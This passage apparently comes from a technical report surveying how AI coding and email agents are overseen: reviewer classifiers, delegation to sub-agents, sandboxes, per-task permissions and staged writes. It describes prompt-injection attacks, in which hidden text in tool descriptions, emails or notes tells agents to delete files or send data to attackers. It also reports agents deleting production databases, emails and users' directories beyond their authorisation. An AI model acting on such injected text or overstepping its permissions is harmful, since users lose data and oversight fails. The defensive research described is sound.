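The table doesn't rank the products, because each reviewer judged the actions of its own agent. The numbers are also noisy. Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times under the original requests and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

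This study suggests that when a model replaces the user as reviewer, some of the user's knowledge is lost. Anthropic's 1,053 testers were much worse than auto mode at spotting commands that were dangerous on their face. But users often know whose files they may delete without having said so, and a model can't gain that knowledge by reviewing more carefully. An attentive user could have refused many of the actions these reviewers approved, provided the approval prompt showed whose files were involved.

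Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models recognised both risk and the user's intent better. In Yang and colleagues' tests, though, a stronger model didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any requests at the reasoning stage, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. False alarms on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134. The two findings are compatible if a stronger model is better at recognising a dangerous command but no better at guessing an unstated rule.

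The study also bears on Anthropic's decision to hide tool results from its classifier. Yang and colleagues built a common test procedure and ran it with nine models. With the original requests, adding tool results didn't reduce misses overall. Once the request stated the limits, misses fell from 58% to 9%, and adding tool results reduced them to 2%. To enforce a rule about ownership, a reviewer has to know who owns the job the agent wants to cancel, and it can't tell that from a job number alone. A developer who states limits clearly therefore has more reason to let the reviewer see tool results, but has to weigh this against the risk of hostile text in them.

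Some of Codex's remaining misses come from its policy. Its reviewer rates both how well the user authorised an action and how much harm the action could do. In one run with the limits stated, among the actions it rated as poorly authorised, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. OpenAI designed Auto-review to stop serious or hard-to-reverse harm, so it may have intended some of these approvals, even though the benchmark counts them as errors.

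Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the reviewers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. Yang and colleagues took the stated limits from the answer key, so the limits were always complete and correct. Real users will forget some limits and get others wrong, and the study didn't test how much that matters.

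### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. From May to June 2026, it collected sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

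Serious harm (severity 7 or higher) that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Anthropic found a gap between the two modes at every severity level it tested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and flagging may work differently in the two modes. Suppose 63 of every 100,000 sessions in each mode contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 2,625 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though both modes were equally safe. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to grade a random sample of all sessions or report how many it flagged in each mode.

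Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode didn't become the default until August. They may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic recommends for important production systems, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. They may also have given auto mode longer tasks, with more chances for something to go wrong, which would bias the comparison in the other direction. Still, the result agrees with the controlled study of testers, where everyone saw the same kind of prompt. Together, the two results make it fairly likely that auto mode is safer than approval prompts as most people use them, but neither shows that it is safer than careful review by someone who knows the system.

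### Is the user still an approver?

An agent is hard to place on Feng's scale when a model approves its actions. Feng and colleagues count an AI system as the user only if it issued the initial request. Auto mode's classifier didn't issue the request, so the user is still the person who did, and the classifier's approvals don't count as user involvement.

An interactive session in auto mode fits level 4 better than level 5, although its user does less than a typical level 4 approver, who signs off on consequential actions. The user can still interrupt, add rules that always trigger a prompt, and take over approvals after repeated denials, whereas a level 5 agent offers its user only logs and an off-switch. Level 4 also fits because Feng and colleagues describe level 4 agents as contacting the user only about obstacles they can't resolve. If the same agent runs unattended, with nobody to ask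 and no way to send it new instructions, it is at level 5, even though the reviewer is identical.

Auto mode has a different rating on Safin and Balta's version of the scale. Their level 5 allows a person to monitor the agent and intervene, so auto mode is at level 5 most of the time and drops to level 4 when it hands approvals back to the user. They rate their mail-sorting system the same way, at level 5 while it sends mail by itself and level 4 when it passes an uncertain item to an expert.

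Under Feng's definition, a coordinating agent that gives a sub-agent a task is the sub-agent's user, so if it must also approve the sub-agent's actions, the sub-agent is at level 4. If an identical model approves the same actions but did not assign the task, its approval has no effect on the level. A statement of who approves a payment is therefore much more informative than the level for someone who wants to know whether a person will see the payment before it goes out.

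### When delegation suits a task

Safin and Balta describe a form of delegation in which the coordinating agent splits off a sub-task, gives a specialised sub-agent suitable tools and information, and uses the result without involving a person. They recommend this when the sub-task is defined well enough for a specialised agent to do it reliably and the rules allow delegation without a person's approval.

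The mail-sorting system has two sub-agents. One summarises each document, imitating how the experts used to skim it before choosing a department. The other uses the summary and the classifier's output to write a justification for the choice. The system produces this justification for every item, so there is a record even for mail that no expert reviewed. Both jobs are narrow, and neither requires sending anything.

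Splitting up a task can also make the result worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with several kinds of multi-agent system. The largest gain over a single agent was 80.8%. On planning tasks, where each step has to respect constraints set by earlier ones, every multi-agent design did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. The agents shared a fixed computing budget, and coordination left less of it for reasoning. Extra agents also tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent already got more than 45% right. If that threshold holds for today's much stronger models, delegation will improve accuracy on fewer tasks.

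Checks between agents matter too. When agents worked independently and nothing checked their output, the system amplified errors 17.2-fold. Designs that validated intermediate results caught more mistakes before they spread. A person who handles a sub-task often checks results informally, for instance by noticing that an invoice total looks ten times too high, so a designer who removes that person needs to add another check there.

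### What passes across the handoff

Suppose the email assistant can search mail, send mail and make payments, and it asks a sub-agent to find an invoice. The sub-agent only needs to search mail. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a delegating agent should never pass on all its authority, only access to the resources that the sub-task requires. The paper also proposes rules for which permissions an agent may grant to others, since an agent can be competent to make payments but a poor judge of which other agents to trust with them. If an agent behaves suspiciously, the system should revoke permissions along the whole chain of delegation.

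Claude Code follows part of this advice. Most of its built-in sub-agents have a restricted set of tools, and they inherit the main session's permission rules. A deny rule that the user wrote for the main agent therefore also applies to its sub-agents.

The user's intent is harder to pass on than permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a request such as "triage these tickets" states a goal but sets no limits that software could check. It contrasts this with an explicit "authorization envelope", a record of which operations, data and recipients a task may involve, how long the permission lasts, and how far the agent may delegate. Without one, a sub-agent must infer its limits from whatever the coordinating agent wrote.

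*MasDrift* (2026) describes how restrictions can be lost when agents hand tasks to sub-agents. Each handoff includes the goal, because the sub-agent can't start without it, but a restriction such as "don't touch the originals" may be weakened in one summary and left out of the next. The paper cites an incident in which a sub-agent deleted most of a user's home directory. OpenAI traced it to an agent with access to the whole file system, which the user's request had never authorised. Narrower access would have limited the damage even if the instructions had lost every restriction.

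A similar loss can happen within a single agent. If a user tells Claude Code "don't push", auto mode's classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. The classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation at each check, so the restriction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must hold, because the harness stores rules separately from the conversation.

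Auto mode checks a sub-agent's work at three points:

- **Before it starts.** The classifier reads the task description and can block it. Inside the sub-agent's session, the coordinating agent's instruction takes the place of a user's message, so a later reviewer might assume that the user had authorised the whole task. At launch, the classifier can still compare the task with what the user actually said.
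- **While it works.** Each action goes through the same rules and classifier as in the main session.
- **When it finishes.** The classifier reviews the sub-agent's actions and final report, in case hidden instructions in something it read changed its behaviour. If the classifier finds a problem, it adds a warning to the report, but still delivers it.

The final check is advisory, since the coordinating agent can ignore the warning. Withholding the report would be safer, but one false alarm could then waste hours of work. A designer could withhold only reports that lead directly to an action that can't be undone, such as a payment.

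### Tracing a mistake back to its source

Safin and Balta say that a sub-agent's errors are harder to attribute than those in a direct human decision. Suppose one sub-agent reads an invoice for €1,200 as €12,000, a second prepares the payment and a third sends it. The error becomes visible when the money leaves the account, but the agent that sent it did what it was asked. An official who made the same mistake could explain what they read and why they entered that amount. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) adds that each handoff may compress the context and leave agents with different understandings of the task, which makes responsibility harder to reconstruct.

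Researchers have tried to automate the search for the source of a failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the problem for a transcript of *n* steps, *h*₁ to *h*ₙ. People first mark the earliest step *e* whose error caused the failure, and an automated method then tries to predict that step. Step accuracy is the probability that the predicted step *ê* equals *e*. Agent accuracy is the probability that the same agent produced both steps. For example, if the invoice reader acted at steps 2, 5 and 9 and made its mistake at step 2, a prediction of step 5 identifies the right agent but the wrong step.

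Agent accuracy can therefore never be lower than step accuracy. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found markedly lower step accuracy for every method it compared. Knowing which agent made the error is enough to decide which one to retest or replace, but repairing the damage requires knowing the step, because everything after it may depend on the wrong amount.

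Long transcripts make a mistake harder to trace because they put more steps between it and its visible effect. Safin and Balta recommend preserving the audit trail across each handoff and limiting what sub-agents can do. For the invoice, the trail would include each sub-agent's instructions, permissions and result. An auditor could then see that the amount was already wrong when the first sub-agent handed it over, without retracing every step of the other two.

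## Restricting tools and permissions

A sub-agent without a payment tool can't overpay an invoice, even if it misreads the amount. Restrictions like this lower an agent's agency, and they work whether or not a person or reviewing model detects the mistake.

Two of the tactics that Safin and Balta describe can restrict tools. Tool provisioning determines which tools an agent has, and tool fencing limits how the agent can use them. A fence can limit a tool's targets, for example by confining a search tool to one collection of documents. It can also limit the values in a call, for example by rejecting any change to a field that only officials may fill in.

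Their mail-sorting system uses both techniques. The designers added new tools for extracting text and sending email. The organisation's document system offered many more operations than sorting mail requires, so they blocked all write operations outside that job.

### One database tool, four limits

Suppose an online shop's support agent has a tool called "update_record", which takes a database, a table, a row, a field and a new value. A customer wants to change the delivery address on order 1042.

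| Limit | How it applies here | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | The prompt tells the agent to change only the address on order 1042 | Anything the tool can do, if the model misreads or ignores the prompt |
| Provisioning | The developer replaces the tool with a read-only lookup | No bad changes, but the agent can't update the address either |
| Fence on targets | The tool reaches only the shop's orders table | A changed price, or a new address on someone else's order |
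| Fence on values | The tool accepts only row 1042 and the address field | A wrong address on the right order |

The limit on values works only if the harness takes the order number from the customer's ticket. If the model supplied the number instead, it could supply a different one, either by mistake or because someone had manipulated it.

Unlike written instructions, limits enforced by software don't depend on the model's compliance. Safin and Balta put limits in the tool's validation code, so the tool rejects a forbidden call before executing it. A database could enforce a similar limit through the agent's account permissions, and an operating system can restrict access to files and the network.

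Developers often have to add their own checks on individual tool calls. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several agent frameworks and found that they control which tools an agent gets but don't authorise each call by default. If such a framework gave the support agent "update_record", the agent could change any row. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also recommends limiting what a tool returns, so a lookup of order 1042 might leave out the customer's card number.

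### Limits given only in words

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents exceed limits that nothing enforces. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond its user's request, and built 286 test tasks from them. In one, the user asks for help with a programming error and tells the agent to consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

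Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for 6,864 runs in total. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, effort and harness. It was about the same at low and high reasoning effort. In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%), so defences against prompt injection wouldn't solve the problem.

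Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one. That conclusion is too broad, because every task they tested was based on a known case of overreach and included some pressure towards it. Everyday tasks probably include less of this pressure. For the tested tasks, the count may be too low, since it includes only the oversteps that the researchers listed in advance.

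The benchmark also provides little evidence on how agents handle clear prohibitions. Posting on the forum counts as an overstep because the user hadn't authorised it, not because the user had forbidden it. Clear instructions are worth writing, since the coding agents in Yang and colleagues' tests stayed in scope once the request stated every limit. But an explicit instruction can fail. One researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, and it began deleting the researcher's email anyway.

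Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This is only a correlation, and the simulated user refused every overstep an agent proposed, whereas real users approve many of them.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent working for the software company PocketOS found a credential with far broader permissions than its task required and used it to delete the company's production database.

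A coding agent that can run shell commands can use any password or access key it finds, so its agency includes whatever those credentials allow. Reviewing the agent's list of tools therefore wouldn't have revealed this danger. The most direct safeguard would have been a credential without permission to delete databases, which would have worked wherever the agent found it and whatever the agent believed it was doing.

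Keeping the credential away from the agent would also have worked. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent can't misuse a credential that doesn't exist in its context, however it reasons. For a coding agent, "context" has to include every file it can open, because leaving a key out of the prompt doesn't help if the key is in a settings file the agent can read.

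*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar incident that happened before the one at PocketOS, in which a coding agent at Replit deleted a live production database during a code freeze. The agent had access to the database, and empty inputs had confused it. Read-only access would have prevented that deletion too.

### Sandboxes

Codex has separate settings for its sandbox and its approvals. The sandbox mode determines what the agent's commands can do. In read-only mode, they can't change files. In workspace-write mode, they can edit files in the project folder but have no network access by default. Full-access mode removes the sandbox.

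The approval policy determines when Codex requests approval before acting. Depending on the policy, Codex requests approval for every command outside a trusted set, when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, or never. A person usually answers these requests, but an automated reviewer can do so instead.

These settings correspond closely to agency and autonomy. In workspace-write mode with approvals off, the agent works alone, but commands that need the network fail. In full-access mode with approvals off, the agent can do anything the user's account can do without anyone checking first.

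AgentBound applies a similar idea to tools from outside suppliers. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. The programs that provide them, called MCP servers, often run with all the privileges of the agent's own software, so a malicious server could read a user's private keys and send them to an attacker.

In AgentBound, each server has a manifest file that lists the general abilities it needs, such as reading files or using the network. When the agent starts the server, the user approves specific folders and web addresses. AgentBound then runs the server in a container that blocks everything else.

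Suppose an agent writes documentation for a program, using one server to read the code and another to fetch web pages. An attacker changes a tool's description to instruct the model to erase each file after reading it and send the contents to a hostile website. Both attempts fail because the first server has read-only access to the code and the second can reach only the documentation site.

In tests with malicious servers, AgentBound stopped nine attacks, all of which needed files, commands or websites that the permissions didn't allow. It couldn't stop attacks that stayed within the permissions. For example, a server that provides the time instructed the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with another tool. The transfer tool was allowed to make transfers, and AgentBound doesn't check who receives them.

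Bühler and colleagues also had language models write the manifests. They report that developers found 80.9% of them correct, but developers gave only 21 clear verdicts on 96 manifests. In a separate comparison with handwritten manifests for 48 servers, 23 of the 29 differences were abilities that the generated version left out. Such omissions are fairly safe, but they could stop a server from doing its job.

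### Least privilege for each task

The principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. An email agent's task changes with every request, so a fixed set of permissions will usually be too broad or too narrow.

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, calculate the permissions for each request. Services such as Gmail already group their operations into permissions that a user can grant to an outside app. The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope looks for the set of permissions that minimises

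∑ cost(v) · x(v)

Here x(v) is 1 if the set includes permission v and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(v) is the number of operations that v allows. The set must cover every operation in the plan. In an invented example, a plan needs to list events and read a calendar's settings. One permission covers both but allows 12 operations, while two narrower ones allow 3 and 2. MiniScope picks the narrower pair, because its total of 5 is lower than 12, and prompts the user to grant it.

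MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent and checks every call. Suppose the agent has permission to read mail and opens a message with a hidden instruction to delete that message after replying. The agent's new plan requires permission to delete, so the user sees a request that doesn't fit the task and can refuse it. But if the user has already let the agent send mail, MiniScope wouldn't block a hidden instruction to send private messages to a stranger, because it doesn't check recipients.

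*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks both the tool and the values in each call against its rules. For example, a user might ask an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice.

1. A language model reads the request and writes rules that allow only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. The model proposes rules that also allow reading mail and posting to Slack.
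3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the rules so that the agent can post only to that name.
4. A message in the inbox tells the agent to forward everything to an attacker. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call.

Progent must let the rules grow in step 2 without letting an attacker expand them in step 4. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current rules allow and A(P′) is the set under the proposed rules, Progent accepts the change automatically only when

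A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A change to an agent's permission rules needs approval unless the new rules allow nothing that the old ones didn't. A solver, not a language model, checks this condition. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, only 6% of updates needed approval.

Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. In that test, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so the solver's check never blocked anything and the improvement came from the rules that the model wrote. The initial rules alone reduced the rate to 2.5%. With manual approval it was 0%, but Shi and colleagues assumed a security-conscious reviewer who would reject a malicious recipient, and the people in the approval studies were much less reliable.

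*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that hostile tool results could lead it to relax them. The solver can show that new rules are broader than the old ones, but it can't show whether the task needs the extra permission.

### Separating instructions from data in CaMeL

CaMeL gives trusted instructions and untrusted data to different models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes the earlier design. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, and extracts the values the plan needs. The quarantined model can't call tools or send instructions to the privileged model. An interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

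Suppose the user asks the agent to send a financial report to the auditor whose address is in Dana's note. The plan is to read the note, extract the address and send the report. If the note also contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox, the agent doesn't follow it, because the plan has no such step.

An attacker could still put a false address in the note, so CaMeL labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before the report is sent, a policy checks these labels and can block the call if the recipient isn't allowed to read the report. An ordinary sandbox would miss this attack. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox permits email at all, an injected prompt can leak data in a plausible message.

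This design suits tasks the user can describe in advance. It is awkward for a request such as "do what Alice's email says", because the privileged model would have to plan the steps without reading the email. Progent handles that request by expanding its rules, but then someone has to decide whether each expansion is legitimate.

### Standing rules

A standing rule lets the user decide in advance whether an agent may take a type of action. Yan's study of people outside the software industry compared such rules with approving every action and with automated review. Its 113 participants, recruited in August 2026, all supervised the same 18 simulated actions, including seven in which the agent overreached, for example by buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

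For the automated-review group, a model decided in advance which actions could run without asking. The standing-rules group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
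|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent on decisions, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The adjusted gap between standing rules and automated review was 14.5 points, but it wasn't reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The automated reviewer blocked nothing itself and passed all seven overreaching actions to the user, so the result is weak evidence about reviewers, such as auto mode, that can refuse an action.

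Standing rules did badly mainly because they left most decisions open. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The group faced 245 overreaching actions. The "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 run. Participants had to decide on the other 199 during the day, and they approved 133.

"Ask" was often a sensible choice because the categories were broad. The spending category, for example, covered both booking the airport ride the user requested and buying an unrequested lounge pass. Participants set only six "never" rules outside the private-information category, and these blocked 11 overreaching actions but also 11 that the task required.

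That doesn't explain the choices about private information, where every action in the simulation was overreach. Of the 35 participants, 23 still chose "ask", and they approved 32 of the 46 requests. Choosing "never" would have blocked every request without interfering with the task. However, participants didn't know what the assistant would do, so they may have wanted to be able to approve some requests.

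It is less clear why this group approved so much more when prompted. Part of the reason may be that "never" rules blocked some actions that people would have refused if prompted. But even counting every automatic block as a refusal, 60% of the overreaching actions ran, compared with 40% when people had to review every action. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because this group saw fewer prompts. Perhaps people who have just set rules assume the dangerous cases are already covered, but the study didn't test this.

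Yan assigned some later participants only to the standing-rules group, which weakens the comparison. In the original randomised sample, the gap between standing rules and per-action approval was larger, at 25.0 points, though only 16 people had set rules. The study also lasted one simulated day, with no real money or data at risk.

Rules in everyday language also need software that can tell which actions they cover. Yan built a classifier for this and tested it separately, simulating a "never" rule for each type of action. The classifier failed to block 14% of the tools the rules covered and wrongly blocked 4% of the tools they didn't cover. A user who wants a firm limit on deletion is safer with a rule that names the delete tool, or with an account that doesn't have permission to delete.

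### Lost usefulness and broad exemptions

Restrictions can stop an agent from doing useful work. Users who keep running into them may grant a broad exemption, which could leave the agent less restricted than it would have been under a looser rule. To judge how serious this problem is, designers need to know how many tasks each system prevents an agent from completing, but the published evaluations contain little information about this.

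| System | Effect on completed tasks | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | Little or no reduction across the models tested | 6% of rule changes need approval |
| MiniScope | Not measured | 1–6% more waiting time; in a Gmail simulation, confirmation rates of 18–60%, depending on the user |
| AgentBound | Not measured | Under 1 millisecond per operation, and up to about 400 milliseconds when a server starts |
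| CaMeL | A reduction, according to Shi and colleagues | Developers must change the agent's internal design |

Zhu and colleagues say that MiniScope doesn't affect ordinary tasks because these stay within the permissions the user has granted. This assumes the user has granted every permission the task needs. A short delay also doesn't show that the agent finishes its work, since a blocked call can be very fast.

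Progent's tests show that the type of restriction matters. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a filter that chose a set of tools for each task and removed the rest. With the filter, agents completed fewer tasks and more attacks succeeded. Because the filter ignored the values in each call, it had to either remove a tool that the task needed or leave it open to misuse. Progent avoided much of that trade-off by restricting those values. Agents also completed more tasks when Progent's rules could expand during the work than when they stayed fixed.

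Broad exemptions are common. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start without permission checks. Restrictions didn't necessarily cause these exemptions, since some users may never have wanted any checks. In Yan's study, only 10 of 140 rules were "allow", but people had little reason to seek an exemption during a day of 18 simulated actions.

Developers also grant excessive permissions. Zhu and colleagues examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services and found six configurations that requested more permissions than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 operations but needed only 32. The extra permissions allowed it to change and delete email, although all its features were read-only.

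It is best to start by removing excess permissions like these, because no task depends on them. For permissions that some tasks do need, a sandbox can make most approvals unnecessary, as OpenAI's figures for Codex showed, and so reduce the pressure for exemptions. A user who turns off approval prompts but keeps the sandbox gives up much less protection than one who removes both. If a task needs one more website, the user can add that site to the permitted list without opening the rest of the network.

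## Staging writes so that actions can be undone

Some tasks require changes that a restriction would prevent. For example, an agent that maintains a public office's case records must be able to alter them, which means it can also introduce errors. Write staging reduces the damage from such mistakes. The agent writes its change to a provisional record, such as a draft or a pending entry, and the official record stays the same until a separate step, called the commit, makes the change official. Someone can discard a wrong change before it is committed.

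The alternative to staging writes is to repair the official record afterwards, which few agents can do. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability, and that it was even rarer for outside effects such as payments.

### A two-phase write

Suppose a resident writes to the office with a new address.

1. **Read.** The agent reads the resident's record, which is at version 7.
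2. **Propose.** The agent puts the new address in a pending entry linked to version 7. Other systems, including the one that posts letters, still use the old address.
3. **Check.** A person, a rule or a reviewing model compares the pending entry with the resident's letter.
4. **Commit or discard.** The system confirms that the record is still at version 7 and that the pending entry hasn't changed since the check. It then copies the new address into the record, which becomes version 8. If anything fails, the record stays as it is.

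The version test catches changes made to the record while the draft waits, but it can also block harmless commits. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and Yao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that plans to promote a validated data snapshot. A routine audit update and a failed validation would both change the snapshot's version, but only the failed validation would make the promotion unsafe. Testing whether the snapshot is still valid would avoid the false alarm, but the designer would then have to know every condition that affects whether the promotion is safe.

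A commit can also succeed without the agent knowing. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent that pays an invoice, gets no acknowledgement and pays again. If the payment system supports request identifiers, using the same identifier on both requests would let it recognise the second as a repeat.

### Agency or autonomy?

Safin and Balta treat reversibility as part of agency, so they count staging as an agency tactic regardless of any human review around it. A write that would be at level 5 stays at level 4 until someone promotes the draft.

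An office where an official must press "commit" before any address changes is harder to classify, because it combines two tactics. Holding the agent's changes as a draft lowers its agency, and the checkpoint, where a person must press the button, lowers its autonomy. The office could remove either one separately. If, for example, a rule committed every draft after 24 hours unless someone discarded it, the agent would have more autonomy but its writes would still be staged. If the agent instead wrote straight to the record once the official agreed, the checkpoint would remain, but a wrong write would be as hard to undo as it would be without staging.

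The classification also depends on who can commit. If the agent holds the credential for the commit step, it can change the official record, and its agency is level 5 regardless of what the official's screen shows. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen with code. Before agents, the person who approved a merge usually also held the login that carried it out. Now the agent's process may hold that login while a person reviews the change somewhere else, so the merge can happen without approval.

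Their design gives the credential to a separate component, which commits a write only if the recorded decision matches the exact version under review, the policy in force and the steps the agent took. They tested the idea on 271,035 records of past code reviews, translations and writing suggestions. The test shows that a system can build and check such records, but not that doing so prevents mistakes in live use.

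### When several tools must succeed together

Staging is fairly simple when one system holds both the draft and the original. Trofimov and Novikov describe a case with two systems, in which an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but the total is €1,600. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the user has paid €900 for a trip they won't take.

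Early undo systems for agents relied heavily on reversing actions after they ran. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) paired each action with a reverse action, which a language model could write if the developer hadn't supplied one. For databases, GoEX could instead hold a change open until the user committed it or rolled it back. Where no undo existed, it limited the agent's access.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that decides when to act according to whether the effect is reversible. For each tool, a developer writes a small adapter that labels the tool's effects. A holiday booking would work as follows.

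1. **Execute.** The agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car. These reservations are refundable, at least in part, so Atomix makes them immediately. It holds back the confirmation email, which is irreversible, and tells the agent that the email is queued.
2. **Seal.** Once every call has returned, the software coordinating the agent closes the list of what the task has read and what it will change.
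3. **Check the order.** Atomix waits until no earlier task can still change the same bookings. If an earlier task has already changed something the agent relied on, Atomix aborts and tries again.
4. **Settle.** If all is well, Atomix sends the email and treats the reservations as final. Otherwise it cancels the reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

The rule for the third step is that a task T may commit only when

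frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T)

Here e(T) is the task's place in the order, R(T) is everything the task read or will change, and frontier(r) is the point up to which all earlier work on r has finished. Task 12 must wait for task 11 if both involve the same hotel booking, but not if task 11 involves another customer's booking.

Atomix would prevent the over-budget trip only if the developer had labelled the non-refundable flight as irreversible. Atomix would then hold back the purchase until the commit, and a budget check before the commit could stop the purchase. However, the agent would have to plan the rest of the trip without a confirmed seat.

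Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on 30 customer-service tasks in which each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. They counted a run as a clean success if it finished the task without leaving stray or duplicate effects. They separately ran 500 trials in which an email should not have gone out because the task had failed or was out of date.

| Method | Clean successes | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
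|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 |
| Restoring a saved state and replaying | 53% | 200 |
| Reversing completed steps afterwards | 7% | 400 |
| A reserve-and-confirm procedure written for each tool | 3% | 0 |
| No transactions | 0% | 500 |

The gap between 57% and 53% is a single task, so Atomix didn't recover from faults measurably better than replaying did. Its advantage is with emails, which a replay can send again. The reserve-and-confirm procedure also stopped every unwanted email, but it took about 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

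The protection depends on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the email, 300 of the 500 unwanted messages went out. Atomix also doesn't evaluate content, so it would send a well-timed email to the wrong person unless the developer added a check. *Cordon* (2026) describes a similar system that makes such checks part of the commit. Before releasing anything, the system checks where the task's data came from and what the agent was authorized to do. This might catch the raw invoice rows in report.csv if the system had tracked them into the file.

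Even Atomix can't guarantee that two irreversible effects happen together, because it releases them one after the other and the second may fail after the first has gone out. Mohammadi and colleagues say that only the tools can solve this, by supporting a joint commit.

### Undoing an action and undoing its consequences

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring things exactly:

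- a full record of the earlier state exists
- whoever is undoing the change can write that state back without another person's help
- nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change

A backup and the right permissions can restore data, but they can't erase what an outsider has already learned from it. Trofimov and Novikov describe a supplier who acts on an offer before the agent withdraws it. Withdrawing the offer doesn't undo what the supplier has already done. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that reverting a file doesn't retract a software release, and recommends describing undo in terms of consequences rather than commands.

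Undoing an action can itself do damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, a simulated agent edited a file, and then another writer edited it. Restoring the copy from before the agent's edit erased the other writer's work in all eight cases. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file alone when they were on the same line. Staging avoids this problem because a mistake that someone catches in the draft never reaches the shared file.

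### Is sending an email reversible?

Sources disagree on whether sending an email is reversible. Safin and Balta decided against staging for their mail-sorting system because they rate its emails to staff as reversible. Anthropic's usage study, which classed 0.8% of agents' actions as irreversible, gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. *CoAgent* (2026), which describes software for coordinating several agents, lists external mail among the actions with "no reverse at any cost". *Task-State Governance* (2026), however, says that a cancellation message can offset a mistaken notification.

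Part of the disagreement is about what "reversible" means. A sender generally can't take back a delivered email, but can sometimes correct it before it does any harm. Whether that works depends on who received the email, how much time has passed and how much effort the correction takes, as these invented cases illustrate.

| Email sent by mistake | What a correction takes | Sensible label |
|---|---|---|
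| A receipt to the wrong department | A colleague forwards it | Reversible |
| The wrong meeting time to a customer, noticed the day before | A second email | Reversible at a small cost |
| The same email, noticed after the customer has travelled | An apology and perhaps a refund of the fare | Costly to undo |
| One customer's tax details to another | No correction is reliable | Irreversible |

An "undo send" button relies on a brief form of staging, in which the system holds the message for a few seconds before sending it.

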